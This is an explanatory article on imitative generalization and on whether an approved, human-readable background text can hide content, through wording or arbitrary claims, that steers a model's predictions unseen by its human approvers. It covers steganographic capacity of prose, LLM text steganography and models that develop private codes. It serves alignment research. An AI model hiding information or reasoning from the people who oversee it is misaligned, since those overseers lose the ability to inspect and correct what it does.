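# Hidden content in human-readable background texts optimized to guide AI predictions

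## Learning a prior from text that people can read

Imitative generalization, also known as learning the prior, is a proposal in AI alignment research for getting a machine-learning system to generalize from data the way a careful person would. The method searches for a background text, called Z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict known data correctly. People then assume this text is true and use it to predict new cases, and a model learns to imitate their predictions. The method's safety depends on people understanding Z. But a text that reads as ordinary prose might also contain hidden content, which is information in its wording, order or arbitrary details that changes a model's predictions but that no human reader notices. People who approve such a text don't know everything in it that affects the model.

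The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in July 2020 in *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020). Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, wrote up a simplified version and explained it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

In Barnes's example, workers must label photographs of dogs by breed. They know what dogs are but cannot tell one breed from another. No guidebook exists, and they have only a set of correctly labeled photographs, the training data D. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, but the target data D*, the photographs that still need labels, includes huskies on grass.

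A neural network fitted to D can get every husky right with the rule "a lot of white pixels in the lower half means husky" or with a rule about large, fluffy dogs that look rather like wolves. Both rules fit the data equally well, but people prefer the second, even if they have never seen a husky, because they know that a breed's name should depend on the dog and not on the ground under it.

Many functions fit D, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns, so the network's behavior on D* depends on more than D. The learned function may be the one with the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps) reaches most easily. Christiano calls this built-in preference a "somewhat strange prior", where a prior is what one believes before seeing the data. Nobody chose this preference because it leads to sensible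 predictions about dogs or anything else.

In the dog example, someone can easily fix the problem by looking at the grass photographs and correcting the labels, but the proposal is meant for questions that nobody can check. On AXRP, Barnes described the case that worries her most, a model that has learned to work out what will earn a high score in training. This model does at least as well on D as one that tries to describe the world honestly, and it does better wherever the labels contain mistakes, because it reproduces them. The two models can give different answers to questions without labels, and no score would show the difference.

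### The objective

Christiano starts with easier cases. If D and D* are both small, a person can study D and then answer the questions in D* without any machine learning. If D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn to imitate those answers on the rest. This is a comparatively safe use of machine learning because the model's training questions come from the same pool as the questions it later answers. The hard case is when D is also large, say billions of examples, and the person has time to read only a few pages. Z is the text that compresses the lessons of D into those pages.

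The scheme chooses the Z that makes this quantity as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Here x is a question and y its correct answer. Prior(Z) is the human prior, the probability a person would give to Z being true before seeing the data. The reader model f takes a question and a background text, and estimates how probable each answer would seem to a person who assumed the text was true. The first term rewards texts that people find believable, and the second rewards texts that would have led people to the right answers.

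The reader model trains on what people say, never on the correct answers in D, which are used only to compare one Z with another during the search. Christiano insisted on this in the discussion under his post, where he said that facts about the data have to go into Z because storing them in f has no benefit.

The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. For any text Z, log P(Z | D) equals log P(Z) plus the sum of log P(y | x, Z), minus log P(D), which is the same for every text. Summing over the examples separately assumes that, given Z, the answer to one question doesn't depend on the answer to another, so Z must contain whatever links the examples. This separation makes the human part of the work feasible, because a person only has to consider one example at a time, or the plausibility of the text itself.

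In the husky case both rules fit D equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. When the fit differs, even slightly, enough data can outweigh the prior. As an invented example, suppose workers find the snow rule a thousand times less plausible than the wolf rule, which puts it 6.9 behind in natural log probability. Suppose also that, because snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to wolves, workers give the right label on each husky photograph a probability of 0.95 with the snow rule and 0.90 with the wolf rule. The snow rule then gains about 0.054 per photograph and overtakes the wolf rule at the 128th. The penalty for an implausible text applies only once, while a small advantage in fit accumulates with every example in D, and Christiano had billions of examples in mind.

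Read literally, the objective selects the single most probable text. Christiano, however, meant to let Z express uncertainty. His example is a text saying that R0, the number of people one infected person infects, is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3. Strictly, his Prior(Z) measures how far the beliefs in Z depart from people's initial beliefs. Barnes likewise describes the goal as the best distribution over hypotheses. The literal reading is enough for most purposes, and attempts to make the scheme concrete tend to end up with it.

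### Four steps

Barnes breaks the procedure into four steps.

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how plausible each answer in D is on the assumption that a given text is true. One model learns to predict the first kind of judgement and another learns to predict the second. Since people are poor at stating probabilities outright, they would in practice compare two texts, or two answers, and say which is likelier.
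2. A search over possible texts finds the Z with the highest total score, using the two models in place of the people.
3. As the search moves to new texts, people supply fresh judgements about the current Z and both models retrain on them. Otherwise the models would soon be scoring texts unlike any they had learned from.
4. People take the final Z as given and answer a sample of the questions in D*. A last model learns to imitate these answers and handles the rest of D*.

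In the dog example, Z is an instruction book. The search tries out different instructions, and the one about snow scores poorly under the workers' simulated judgements. Real workers then receive the resulting book. They look at a husky on grass, read that huskies are large, fluffy and rather like wolves, and label it correctly. The only risky step, from snow to grass, therefore relies on human judgement.

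Several readers of Christiano's post doubted that the scheme had removed the influence of the network's own prior, since a network still does the imitating in the last step. He replied that the network now answers only the kind of questions it trained on, and that networks do well on those. Daniel Kokotajlo countered with the example of a model that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) probability of giving a catastrophic answer each time. For large N, the model would give no catastrophic answers in training about 90% of the time, but would give at least one afterwards about 63% of the time. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees good behaviour only on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy, but argued that without the scheme nobody even knows enough to tell which answers are bad.

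### What people have to understand

The legibility requirement, as it may be called, is that people can understand what Z says and judge whether it is plausible. It matters at two steps. When people judge a text's plausibility, their judgment constrains the outcome only if they are judging the same content that later shapes the predictions. When they answer questions from D*, their answers are supposed to follow from claims they have understood, so that anyone who objects to an answer can find the claim behind it and dispute that claim.

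In imitative generalization, the explanation is also the basis for the predictions, since a text scores well only if people who rely on it get the answers right. A simpler scheme would train a model to predict, have it attach an explanation, and penalize explanations that seem suspicious. Nothing in that scheme ties the explanation to the reasoning that produced the prediction, so the two could differ.

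Christiano argued in the comments that this design would keep Z readable, because Z has "no purpose other than to help a human make predictions". That is persuasive as long as people make the predictions. But the search uses predictions from models of people far more often than predictions from people, and it can exploit any imitation gap, meaning any difference between what the reader model predicts from a text and what a person would predict.

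Text was the obvious first form for Z because people already share theories, rules of thumb and rough estimates in writing, and are used to judging written claims before seeing the evidence. Christiano imagined a few pages of explicit forecasting models, background assumptions and guesses at a wide range of quantities. A person can judge how plausible such pages seem, or accept them for the sake of argument and work out what they imply about a particular question.

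Barnes saw three problems with text. A Z that held everything useful would be very long, and a person might need an impractical amount of time to work through it. Searching over long strings is also hard because text is discrete, so there is no gradient for finding small changes that would improve the score. People might propose the changes instead, and a model could learn to imitate their proposals. She thought the biggest problem was that some knowledge may be impossible to express in words at any reasonable length. Writing down what a vision model knows about images would take an enormous text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions on protein folding that a person could follow.

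The three standard objections all concern texts that contain too little, or that nobody can find or finish reading. None of them covers hidden content, where a text conveys more to a model than to a person. One commenter under Christiano's post had touched on that possibility in passing.

### Texts too long to read

Christiano and Barnes both address the problem of length with methods that let people supervise work too large for them to inspect. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of a model to answer, and the model then learns to give the resulting answers directly. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. With either method, Z could grow from a few pages to a library. The debaters would argue over what to predict about x if everything in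 Z were true, quoting passages as needed, and the judge would need to understand only a small part of Z.

The library does not have to exist in full. Christiano suggested that a second model could stand in for it, for instance by producing the i-th word of Z on request. He doubted that flat text in this form would work and preferred a tree of summaries that a person could open one level at a time. Legibility then requires only that a person can understand any passage they are shown, even though nobody has read the whole library.

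Judging the plausibility of such an object is harder than using it. Geoffrey Irving's *learning the smooth prior*, a set of notes written at DeepMind in January 2021, also moves from a wall of text to a generative model, and finds that it is hard to assign joint probabilities to similar statements. If Z is in effect everything the model can be made to state, Prior(Z) is the probability that all those statements are true together. A thousand independent statements, each 99% certain, are all true with a probability of only about 0.00004, while a thousand rewordings of one such statement are all true with a probability of about 99%. Real collections fall somewhere between, with no sharp line between the two kinds. In Irving's example, a sentence about huskies changes by small steps, such as "large" to "big", until it is about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence means nearly the same as the one before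 it, but the first and last are unrelated.

A person who can hold only a few statements in mind at a time cannot reliably work out the probability of all the statements together from the probabilities of small groups. A four-sided die shows why. Take the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Any two of them occur together with probability 1/4, but all three never do. If we replace the last event with "1", every pair still has probability 1/4, but now all three also occur together with probability 1/4. Someone who knew only the pair probabilities could not tell whether all three events can occur together.

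### Annotated networks and weights

To address the third problem, that some knowledge is hard to put into words, Barnes proposed making Z a neural network with written annotations describing what its parts do. The search would adjust the weights and annotations together, so that people find the combination plausible and make good predictions when they trust it. For example, the annotations might describe one neuron as responding to dogs' ears and the final one as indicating a husky. People could then leave the low-level work to the machine. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling the photographs. With a purely written Z, that person would have to follow instructions to compute edges pixel by pixel, but they could manage the job with labelled detectors for ears, tails and coats.

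Annotations can be wrong in ways that the data will not always expose. A snow detector labeled "husky" scores perfectly on D. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch the error, since a person who sees the "husky" unit fire without any input from ears, tail or coat has good reason to be suspicious. On AXRP she raised an extreme version, a hypothesis that only tells people to copy the output of some large network. It gets all the training answers right, but people still have to trust a black box on questions they cannot check. The human prior has to penalize this hypothesis enough that one that makes the network's structure explicit scores higher. Barnes thought this possible but was unsure how to represent Z so that such a hypothesis would exist.

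Christiano's view moved in the same direction. About a year after his post, he wrote in the comments that he had first pictured Z as much larger than a neural network, with some model distilling it, but had mostly given up this picture. To compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to capture what that network knows, so he now expected Z to be about the same size as the network's parameters and to look a lot like its weights. He added that this seemed really hard and was perhaps only a restatement of the original problem. Irving reached a similar view in his notes, so the two people who did most to examine large versions of Z both came to doubt that its final form would be prose. Any weakness of prose therefore matters less, but the question of hidden content remains, because annotations are also text that a search optimizes and a person has to believe.

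*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a later report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked on these problems, describes a version that uses no text. It represents a person's understanding as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and searches for the change to the diagram that would let the person predict best. The report calls this "even more speculative" than amplification and debate. It also gives a case in which the scheme fails even if every technical difficulty is solved. The diagram that predicts best may contain none of the variables that people care about, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. A person who adopted it could predict what a camera will record without being able to say whether a thief had been there.

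Imitative generalization remains a research proposal. In April 2021 Barnes told AXRP that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", only a direction that looked right and some wholly impractical versions that would roughly do the job. Christiano wrote that if anything like it succeeded, the credit would belong to whoever solved the machine-learning problems. No one appears to have published an implementation of the full loop since, though a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence on hidden content therefore comes from systems that share part of the design, usually a text that one model optimizes and another reads.

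## How much information ordinary prose can carry besides its meaning

After deciding on the content of a text, a writer still has to choose the words, the order of the facts and where sentences end. Readers seldom care about these choices, so the choices can carry information without changing the meaning. This information is measured in bits. A choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits, so a choice between two carries one bit.

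### The choices on one page

Suppose the instruction book in Barnes's dog example could call huskies "big" or "large". If both words are equally natural, the choice carries 1 bit. If writers prefer "large" nine times in ten, it carries only about 0.47 bits on average, because the word is easier to guess. Twenty facts that don't depend on each other can appear in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, so their order can carry log2(20!), or about 61 bits. At each of the 19 gaps between those facts, the writer can also start a new sentence or continue with "and", which gives up to 19 more bits.

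A page might state 20 facts in about 24 words each. With two free choices of synonym per fact, it can carry 40 + 61 + 19 = 120 bits besides its meaning.

The figure of two synonyms per fact is a guess, and people can reword a sentence in many more ways. To score machine translation, Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had annotators write every English wording they could think of for 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. One annotator typically produced a few million wordings per sentence, and all the annotators together produced more than 20 billion. That is between 20 and 35 bits per sentence, or roughly 410 to 690 bits for the page, before counting the order of the facts. These figures are too high in treating every wording as equally natural, and some of the wordings were ungrammatical. But the lists were also incomplete, since independent human translations often differed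 from everything on them.

Working systems that hid messages by editing existing text carried far less. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) cites a rate of 2 bits per tweet for such methods. A tweet then had at most 140 characters and the page has about 2,800, so the page would hold about 40 bits at that rate. The wording of a page can therefore carry between tens and hundreds of bits, and nobody seems to have measured the amount more closely.

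A page of about 2,800 characters carries a few thousand bits of information in total, including its meaning. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character for printed English, which gives 2,800 bits for the page. The paper also reports 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, measured with a language model on 925 stories. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit.) *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports about 4 characters per token in narrative text, so the two figures roughly agree. It also found that text keeps getting easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, so a page deep inside a long document carries somewhat less information.

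The labels of a small dataset can fit in this space. If half of 100 photographs show huskies, a list of which ones do takes 100 bits, which fits on the 120-bit page. With ten equally common breeds, the list takes 332 bits, which fits only under the more generous estimates. A background text with such a list encoded in its wording could score perfectly on D and be useless for D*. The list can be shorter if the visible text already predicts most of the labels. If the stated rules are right about 95% of the photographs in the two-way task, each label needs only 0.29 more bits on average, and 120 bits would be enough to correct the answers for about 420 photographs.

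A small amount of hidden content can have a large effect on predictions. A page is too short to list labels for the billions of examples that Christiano had in mind, but its hidden content can select a rule that the reader model then applies to every example. If the model has already learned 1,024 ways of predicting, 10 bits are enough to select one.

### The prisoners' problem

Cryptographers have studied hidden messages in readable text since 1983, starting from a story about two accomplices in separate prison cells. The warden lets them exchange letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but his agents carry the letters and he reads every word. The prisoners expect a forgery, so they insist on a way to authenticate what they receive. They have to plan their escape in letters that look harmless. Hiding information in an innocent-looking message so that nobody notices it is called steganography.

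*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarizes the result of Simmons's earlier paper, which posed the prisoners' problem. Each letter contains open text and bits that authenticate it. The prisoners can use part of the authentication to carry a hidden message. This leaves the open text unchanged and sacrifices only some protection against forgery. Simmons also showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

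In imitative generalization, the people who approve Z are in the warden's position. Z is the letter, the search is the prisoner who writes it, and the reader model is the prisoner who receives it. Unlike the prisoners, who want to deceive the warden, the search may select a wording simply because it raises the score.

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how detectable hidden content is. He treated the warden's task as a statistical test between two sources, one that produces ordinary messages and one that produces messages with hidden content, and he measured security by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The calculation divides an ordinary message's probability under the ordinary source by its probability under the other source, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over all ordinary messages. The KL divergence is how much evidence one message gives, on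 average, about which source it came from, to a warden who knows both sources perfectly.

Suppose ordinary writers use "big" and "large" equally often, while texts with hidden content use "large" 90% of the time. Each choice between the two words in an ordinary text then gives the inspector, on average, 0.74 bits of evidence that the text has no hidden content. Ten independent choices give 7.4 bits, or odds of about 165 to 1.

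Now suppose instead that the word depends on a label. It is "large" if a certain photograph shows a husky and "big" if it doesn't, and half the photographs show huskies. Each word still appears half the time. To an inspector who doesn't know the labels, the choice looks like a fair coin toss, as it does in ordinary writing. The two sources have the same distribution, so the KL divergence between them is zero.

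If both sources produce every text with the same probability, inspecting a text can't help determine which source it came from. Any test, whether a careful reading, a word count or a much more capable AI, judges only the text, so it must flag texts from both sources equally often. An inspector can therefore catch more hidden messages only by also flagging more texts that contain none.

This argument assumes that the inspector has only the text. Someone who also knew the labels and the convention could read the message, and someone able to run the reader model on a paraphrase could see whether its predictions change. The argument also doesn't show that an optimized Z would escape notice. The objective doesn't reward natural word frequencies, so hidden content might well show up as odd phrasing. But passing inspection is not enough to establish that a text has no hidden content.

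### What language models changed

For a long time the theory had little practical use for text, because nobody could state the probability of an ordinary sentence. A language model can calculate this for its own sentences. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to continue news stories with text that hid random messages. When they left the model's probabilities unmodified, the KL divergence between these texts and GPT-2's ordinary output was 0.00000004 nats. This is very nearly perfect security against an inspector who expects GPT-2's prose, but one who expects a journalist's prose could still notice the difference. Model prose is the right comparison for a background text that people know a model wrote.

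Ziegler and colleagues also showed people the first three sentences of a story and asked whether the next sentence was a likely continuation. At 1 hidden bit per word, sentences with hidden messages did as well as the real ones. At up to 3 bits per word, people accepted them more than half the time. A 480-word page at 1 bit per word would hold 480 bits.

GPT-2's sentences matched the model's own distribution most closely at about 4 bits per word, but people found them less convincing there. The most convincing sentences came from settings that made the model's choices more cautious, which left a statistical trace. Human readers and statistical tests can therefore flag different texts as suspicious. Much of this gap came from the limited quality of GPT-2's writing, and later models write far better.

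Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, hid whole texts in others with the same number of tokens. In one example, a speech praising Julius Caesar and a recipe for roast boar each hide an attack on him. Open models with 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop, were enough to do this. The cover text can also be a technical explanation, according to Project CETI's *When Text Hides Text* (2026), which announced the paper's publication at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

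To check plausibility, Norelli and Bronstein had a language model compute the probability of 1,000 real Reddit texts, each cut to 85 tokens, and of 300 cover texts that each hid one of three texts from that set. The cover texts' probabilities fell within the range of the real ones. But on average the cover texts were less probable than the texts they hid, so comparing the two probabilities could usually identify the original, though an inspector of Z would not have both texts to compare.

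To recover text hidden with this method, the reader needs a secret key and the same model running under identical conditions. The hidden text also has to be fairly predictable. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a random-looking string of characters, the cover text turned into gibberish. A list of labels may be more like that string than like a Reddit post, so the 2019 rates, which are for random messages, are probably the better guide to how many labels a fluent page could hold.

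### The wording channel and the meaning channel

Both of these systems fix the topic and style of the cover text but let its claims vary. Ziegler and colleagues show one passage about Kim Jong Il with two continuations, each hiding a different message. The first says that even South Koreans did not know his birth date, and the second is about who led North Korea first. A reader who believed the first would come away with different beliefs from one who believed the second, so part of the systems' capacity comes from changing what the text claims, not just how it is worded.

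Prose can carry hidden information through two channels. The wording channel uses choices that leave the meaning unchanged, such as synonyms, order and length. The meaning channel uses the choice among different claims that a person would find equally plausible. The 120-bit page used only the wording channel. If the instruction book also gave a husky's average weight, and people found sixteen values equally plausible, the choice of value would add 4 bits through the meaning channel.

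People are better placed to detect the meaning channel, at least when they know the subject. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020), a follow-up, repeated the news-story test with a newer method and reports that judges rejected sentences mostly for factual errors. But background texts are meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, so readers may not be able to tell a false detail from a true one.

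The objective also treats the two channels differently. A text that commits to one of sixteen equally plausible weights is a sixteenth as likely to be true as one that leaves the weight open, so log Prior(Z) falls by 2.77. If the 4 bits only record arbitrary labels, they improve the fit to the data by at most 2.77, so the objective does not increase. Choosing between "big" and "large", however, does not change how likely the text is to be true, so information carried in the wording does not lower the prior. An ideal human prior would thus discourage memorized labels in the claims but not in the wording. Real people are less exact and may not judge a text less plausible because it includes an additional detail. The improvement in fit can also exceed the 2.77 penalty if the 4 bits select a rule that improves predictions on thousands of examples.

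Text can hide information in its wording or in its claims, and a defense against one may not work against the other. Paraphrasing, for example, can scramble the wording but has to preserve the claims. The counterexamples from the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge use both channels.

### A reader that responds

These counts all measure capacity, the most that a text could convey to some reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information, which depends on the reader, as how much a text improves predictions when the reader can use only a given set of methods. An encrypted letter about an enemy's plans contains all the information in the original, but its usable information is about zero for a reader who cannot decrypt it.

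The same text can therefore inform one reader and not another. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied the measure to more than six million Etsy product listings. They had one model decide whether to select each product and trained another to predict the decision from the listing. Listings from after ChatGPT's release held 0.143 bits more usable information about that decision than earlier ones, when the increase could have been at most 0.355 bits. For human readers, who estimated how predictable their own choices were, the change was −0.015 bits, too small to distinguish from zero.

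The listings contain information that one kind of reader uses more than another, but they don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. When Frey and Ethayarajh had a model rephrase older listings without changing the facts, the gain was only 0.018 bits, so most of the increase probably came from what sellers said about their products. The data are also observational, so they cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

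The relevant reader of a background text is f, the model trained to imitate human predictions. A person makes the same prediction whether they read "large" or "big". If f has learned to do the same for every rewording that keeps the meaning, the hundreds of bits in a page's wording don't affect its predictions, and the search cannot use them to raise the score.

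## Whether a text written for human readers can hide anything

A page of prose can hold hundreds of bits of hidden content, but a search favors such content only if it raises the score. In a 2020 comment on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner suggested that some hidden content would get through. Christiano's reply is the main argument for expecting Z to stay readable. How far that argument holds depends on who or what reads Z during the search and afterwards.

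### The exchange under Christiano's post

Steiner asked what would keep the roles of the predictor f and the text Z separate when a search adjusts both. He expected f, which would normally have far more parameters, to store facts about the data. He also thought a large Z might contain patterns that f could learn from but that don't look much like human writing. Developers could penalize any Z that a second model can distinguish from human text. Steiner thought this check would sharply limit the number of "human-incomprehensible bits" in Z. He still expected some to pass, because a check strict enough to block them all would also block anything beyond human knowledge. He saw no comparable way to limit f. If developers penalized f for predicting too well from a random text, f could learn to recognize random texts and do badly only on those.

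Christiano replied that he expected Z to stay readable and f to stay human-like, because f never trains on the correct answers and Z exists only to help people predict.

This argument is sound for a perfect f, because f would respond to a rewording exactly as people do, and the search would have no basis for selecting one wording over another.

Viktoria Malyasova later asked Christiano whether an image classifier built with his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look normal to a person but contain small changes that make a model misread them. Christiano said it would. Like an ordinary image classifier, such a model is trained to reproduce people's judgments, and no trained model is perfect, so it has the same weakness.

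They were discussing altered images, which correspond to x in f(y | x, Z). But Z is also an input to f, and it is more exposed than x because the search picks Z to raise f's score. The photographs in D come from the world, and nobody picks them for that purpose.

### The imitation gap

The imitation gap can be written as a formula. Let H(y | x, Z) be the probability that a real person who has read Z would give to the answer y. The gap is

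Σ [log f(y | x, Z) − log H(y | x, Z)], summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

The score that the search maximizes is then the sum of three parts:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log H(y | x, Z) + imitation gap

The first two parts are what people want from a background text. The search adds all three together, so it gains as much from widening the gap as from improving what people understand. A model also estimates Prior(Z), and the search can exploit errors in that estimate.

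Small errors matter more here than in ordinary use. The figures in this paragraph and the next are original calculations from invented numbers. Suppose the gap caused by f's errors follows a bell curve over all wordings of a text, with an average of zero. The best of a million wordings will then typically have a gap about 4.9 standard deviations above zero. A reader model can therefore look unbiased when developers test it on typical texts and still be badly wrong about the text that optimization selects.

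The errors also add up across examples. If f is too favorable to a text by 0.001 nats per example, the total error over a billion examples is a million nats, while a text that people find a thousand times less plausible loses only 6.9 nats. People would struggle to notice such a small error per example. Even if it were 0.01 nats, they would need around 10,000 judgments to distinguish it from zero by two standard errors, assuming the difference between f and a person varies by about 0.5 nats from one example to the next.

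Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define a closely related measure, the steganographic gap. They take two readers of similar ability, only one of whom knows a code, and measure how much the text improves each reader's performance on a task compared with having no text. The gap is the difference between the two improvements.

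Measuring how much Z improves the performance of f and of the workers removes an ambiguity in the imitation gap. If f has more information about dogs than the workers do, it will outscore them even when Z is a blank page. This adds to the imitation gap although the page has no hidden content. The comparison is still imperfect for a background text because f and a person differ in ability. If f gains more from a long text than a worker does, the reason may be only that it retained more of the text.

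Hidden content can raise the score in three ways. The search may find mistakes in an f built to imitate people. Developers may train f on the correct answers, so that f and Z adapt to each other. Or AI assistants may read Z for people, so that the human judgments also depend on a model.

### Mistakes that a search can find

The closest experiments are games in which one model writes a description of an image and another picks that image out of a small set. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained the picking model on ordinary captions of colored shapes and then froze it. They then trained the writing model to produce whatever text made the frozen model choose correctly among three images. The writing model could use any of about 51,000 tokens.

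On new games, the frozen model chose correctly 94% of the time. Other picking models, trained on different samples of the same kind of captions, chose correctly 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of the tokens in the descriptions came from the vocabulary of the original captions. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence, since the frozen model assigned almost all probability to one choice even for strings unlike anything it had trained on. When they trained the writing model against the average of 30 picking models, which disagreed about nonsense, the accuracy gap closed and 48% of the tokens came from the captions' vocabulary.

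Like f, the frozen model never adapted to the text, so the writing model must have exploited weaknesses that were already there. But any human prior would reject the gibberish that the writing model produced. When Wang and colleagues restricted the descriptions to the 15 words used in the captions, a smaller gap remained, with the frozen model scoring 90% and the others 80%.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested both people and models on games with pairs of cartoon scenes, where guessing gives 50%. One writing model could only choose among 20 captions from a separate captioning system, which stayed unchanged and wrote mostly fluent English. After the writing model had trained with a frozen picking model, the picking model got 93% of the games right and people got 86%. With a different method of choosing among the captions,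 the picking model got 88% and people got 87%.

A gap can therefore appear in text that people can read, but its size depends a good deal on the search method. The comparison with f isn't exact, because these models had learned to pick the right image from human captions, not to make the same choices as people.

In Barnes's procedure, people keep judging the current Z and f retrains on their answers. Neither frozen model received this correction. If f has started to treat "dense" differently from "thick", people who read both versions will give the same answer for each, and f can learn to do the same. Each round corrects f around the texts that the search has reached, and then the search moves on. It isn't clear whether repeated rounds would eliminate f's mistakes or the search would keep finding new ones.

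Christiano's post also proposes a way to make the search easier that would make hidden content harder to detect. Instead of the text, f would read a compact numerical code, which another model would turn into text when a person needed it. Two codes could then produce the same text but lead f to different predictions, and a person reading the text could not see the difference.

### A reader that learns from the correct answers

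If the reader model is trained for accuracy, training can produce a private code between the text and the reader, so hidden content no longer depends on the reader's existing mistakes. Researchers found this problem in systems that produce rationales. A selector picks a few words from a document, a predictor sees only those words and predicts the document's label, and both are trained to get the label right. The selected words should show the reason for the prediction. In a simple example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the selector instead picks a comma for one label and a full stop for the other, and the predictor is almost always right.

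*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports signs of a less obvious code in beer reviews. Most comments on a beer's appearance start with its color, and a selector can learn to pick some colors for favorable reviews and others for unfavorable ones. To a person, color looks like a sensible reason for judging appearance. Accuracy was 76.4% with the selected words and 82.3% with the whole review, which the paper interprets as a sign that the code generalizes poorly. The evidence for the code is indirect. The problem has persisted beyond the early systems, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes it to spurious correlations that, according to the paper, can arise even in clean datasets.

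The experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues that comes closest to an approved background text limited the writing model to captions that people had written for the target image. There were at most five per image, so every caption it could choose was fluent and true. The picking model trained alongside it on the correct answers. When the image-processing parts of both models stayed fixed, people picked correctly 92% of the time, slightly more often than the picking model at 88%. When those parts could adapt as well, the picking model's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

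In one game, the caption "Mike has a hat" was true of both images, so people could only guess, but the model picking the image chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two models had come to use the sentence to mean something else, perhaps a yellow hat or a darker image. A choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, and picking one of two images takes only one bit. In the terms used for background texts, this is the meaning channel, because the captions make different claims and all of them are true.

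A preference for natural text did not prevent the gap. In other games, the writing model chose among machine-written captions, and its picking model beat people by 11 percentage points. The difference was 13 points when Lazaridou and colleagues added a term that favored captions to which the captioning system assigned high probability. Like Prior(Z), this term can rule out a strange caption but does little to determine which of several ordinary ones the writer should choose.

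Christiano's rule that f must never train on the correct answers excludes this kind of adaptation, and these results are a good reason to keep the rule. It would be easy to break by accident. Both f and Z appear in the formula for the score, so a programmer who lets an optimizer adjust both to raise the score will update f along with the text. Developers could also break the rule slightly by training several versions of f and keeping the one that scores best on D. Choosing one of 1,024 versions gives up to 10 bits of selection for accuracy, even if none of them was trained on the answers.

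### Assistants that read for people

If Z is too long for one person to read, people need AI systems to help them judge it. On AXRP, Barnes described two ways to save human effort in debates about such a text. A model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the debates, and once the debaters have been trained, developers can skip the debate and ask one of them for the answer it could have defended. In the version that needs the least human effort, nearly all the judgments about Z come from models that have read parts of it and were trained on the judgments of people who had read very little of it.

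Christiano said in his exchange with Steiner that f predicts either what a person would say or what a person consulting f would say. In the second case, suppose an assistant reads a passage about wolf-like dogs and, because of the passage's wording, reports that the photograph doesn't match. If the person accepts the report, f then learns to predict that answer.

If H stands for the person with the assistant, the imitation gap doesn't reveal the problem, because f may predict the assisted person's judgments perfectly. The discrepancy is now between those judgments and the ones the same person would make reading the passage alone. Fresh human judgments help correct ordinary mistakes in f, but they don't help here because they come from people who use the assistant. Retraining f on them teaches it to respond to the wording as those people do.

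Debate offers some protection, because a debater could win by pointing out that an answer changes when "thick" becomes "dense", provided that it can detect the change and the judge can follow the argument. Christiano made a related point about a Z so long that a model has to produce it word by word on request. If some words affected the final predictions but didn't come up in training, the model that argues about plausibility would gain by looking them up and showing that Z is needlessly complicated. This would expose superfluous passages, but content can be hidden in the wording without them. The husky description has no unnecessary part to point to, because every word in it serves an ordinary purpose.

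The worry about assistants rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment with background texts. Barnes herself said on AXRP that one of the changes needed to make the scheme practical might break it.

### A snow cue in a text about wolf-like dogs

People find the snow rule implausible when they read it, but it can reappear through the wording of a text they accept. In the earlier example, the snow rule had a plausibility penalty of 6.9 but gave the right label on each husky photograph a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.90 under the wolf rule.

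Suppose there is another version of the wolf text that people find exactly as plausible as the plain one, but that calls the coat "dense" instead of "thick". Because of something in its training, this wording makes f give weight to white pixels in the lower half of the photograph. With this text, f gives the right label a probability of 0.95, while the workers still give it 0.90.

The new version gains 0.054 per photograph over the plain wolf text, or 54 over a thousand husky photographs. It fits the data as well as the snow rule does and avoids the 6.9 penalty for implausibility. The search therefore selects it over the other two texts, neither of which hides anything. A worker who reviews it finds a sensible description of a dog, in which every sentence may be true, and approves it.

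### Who labels the target data

The effect of the cue depends on the last step of the procedure. If workers label a sample of D* by reading Z themselves, the cue has no effect, because they respond only to the description of the dog. The final model imitates the workers, so it doesn't learn to respond to the cue either.

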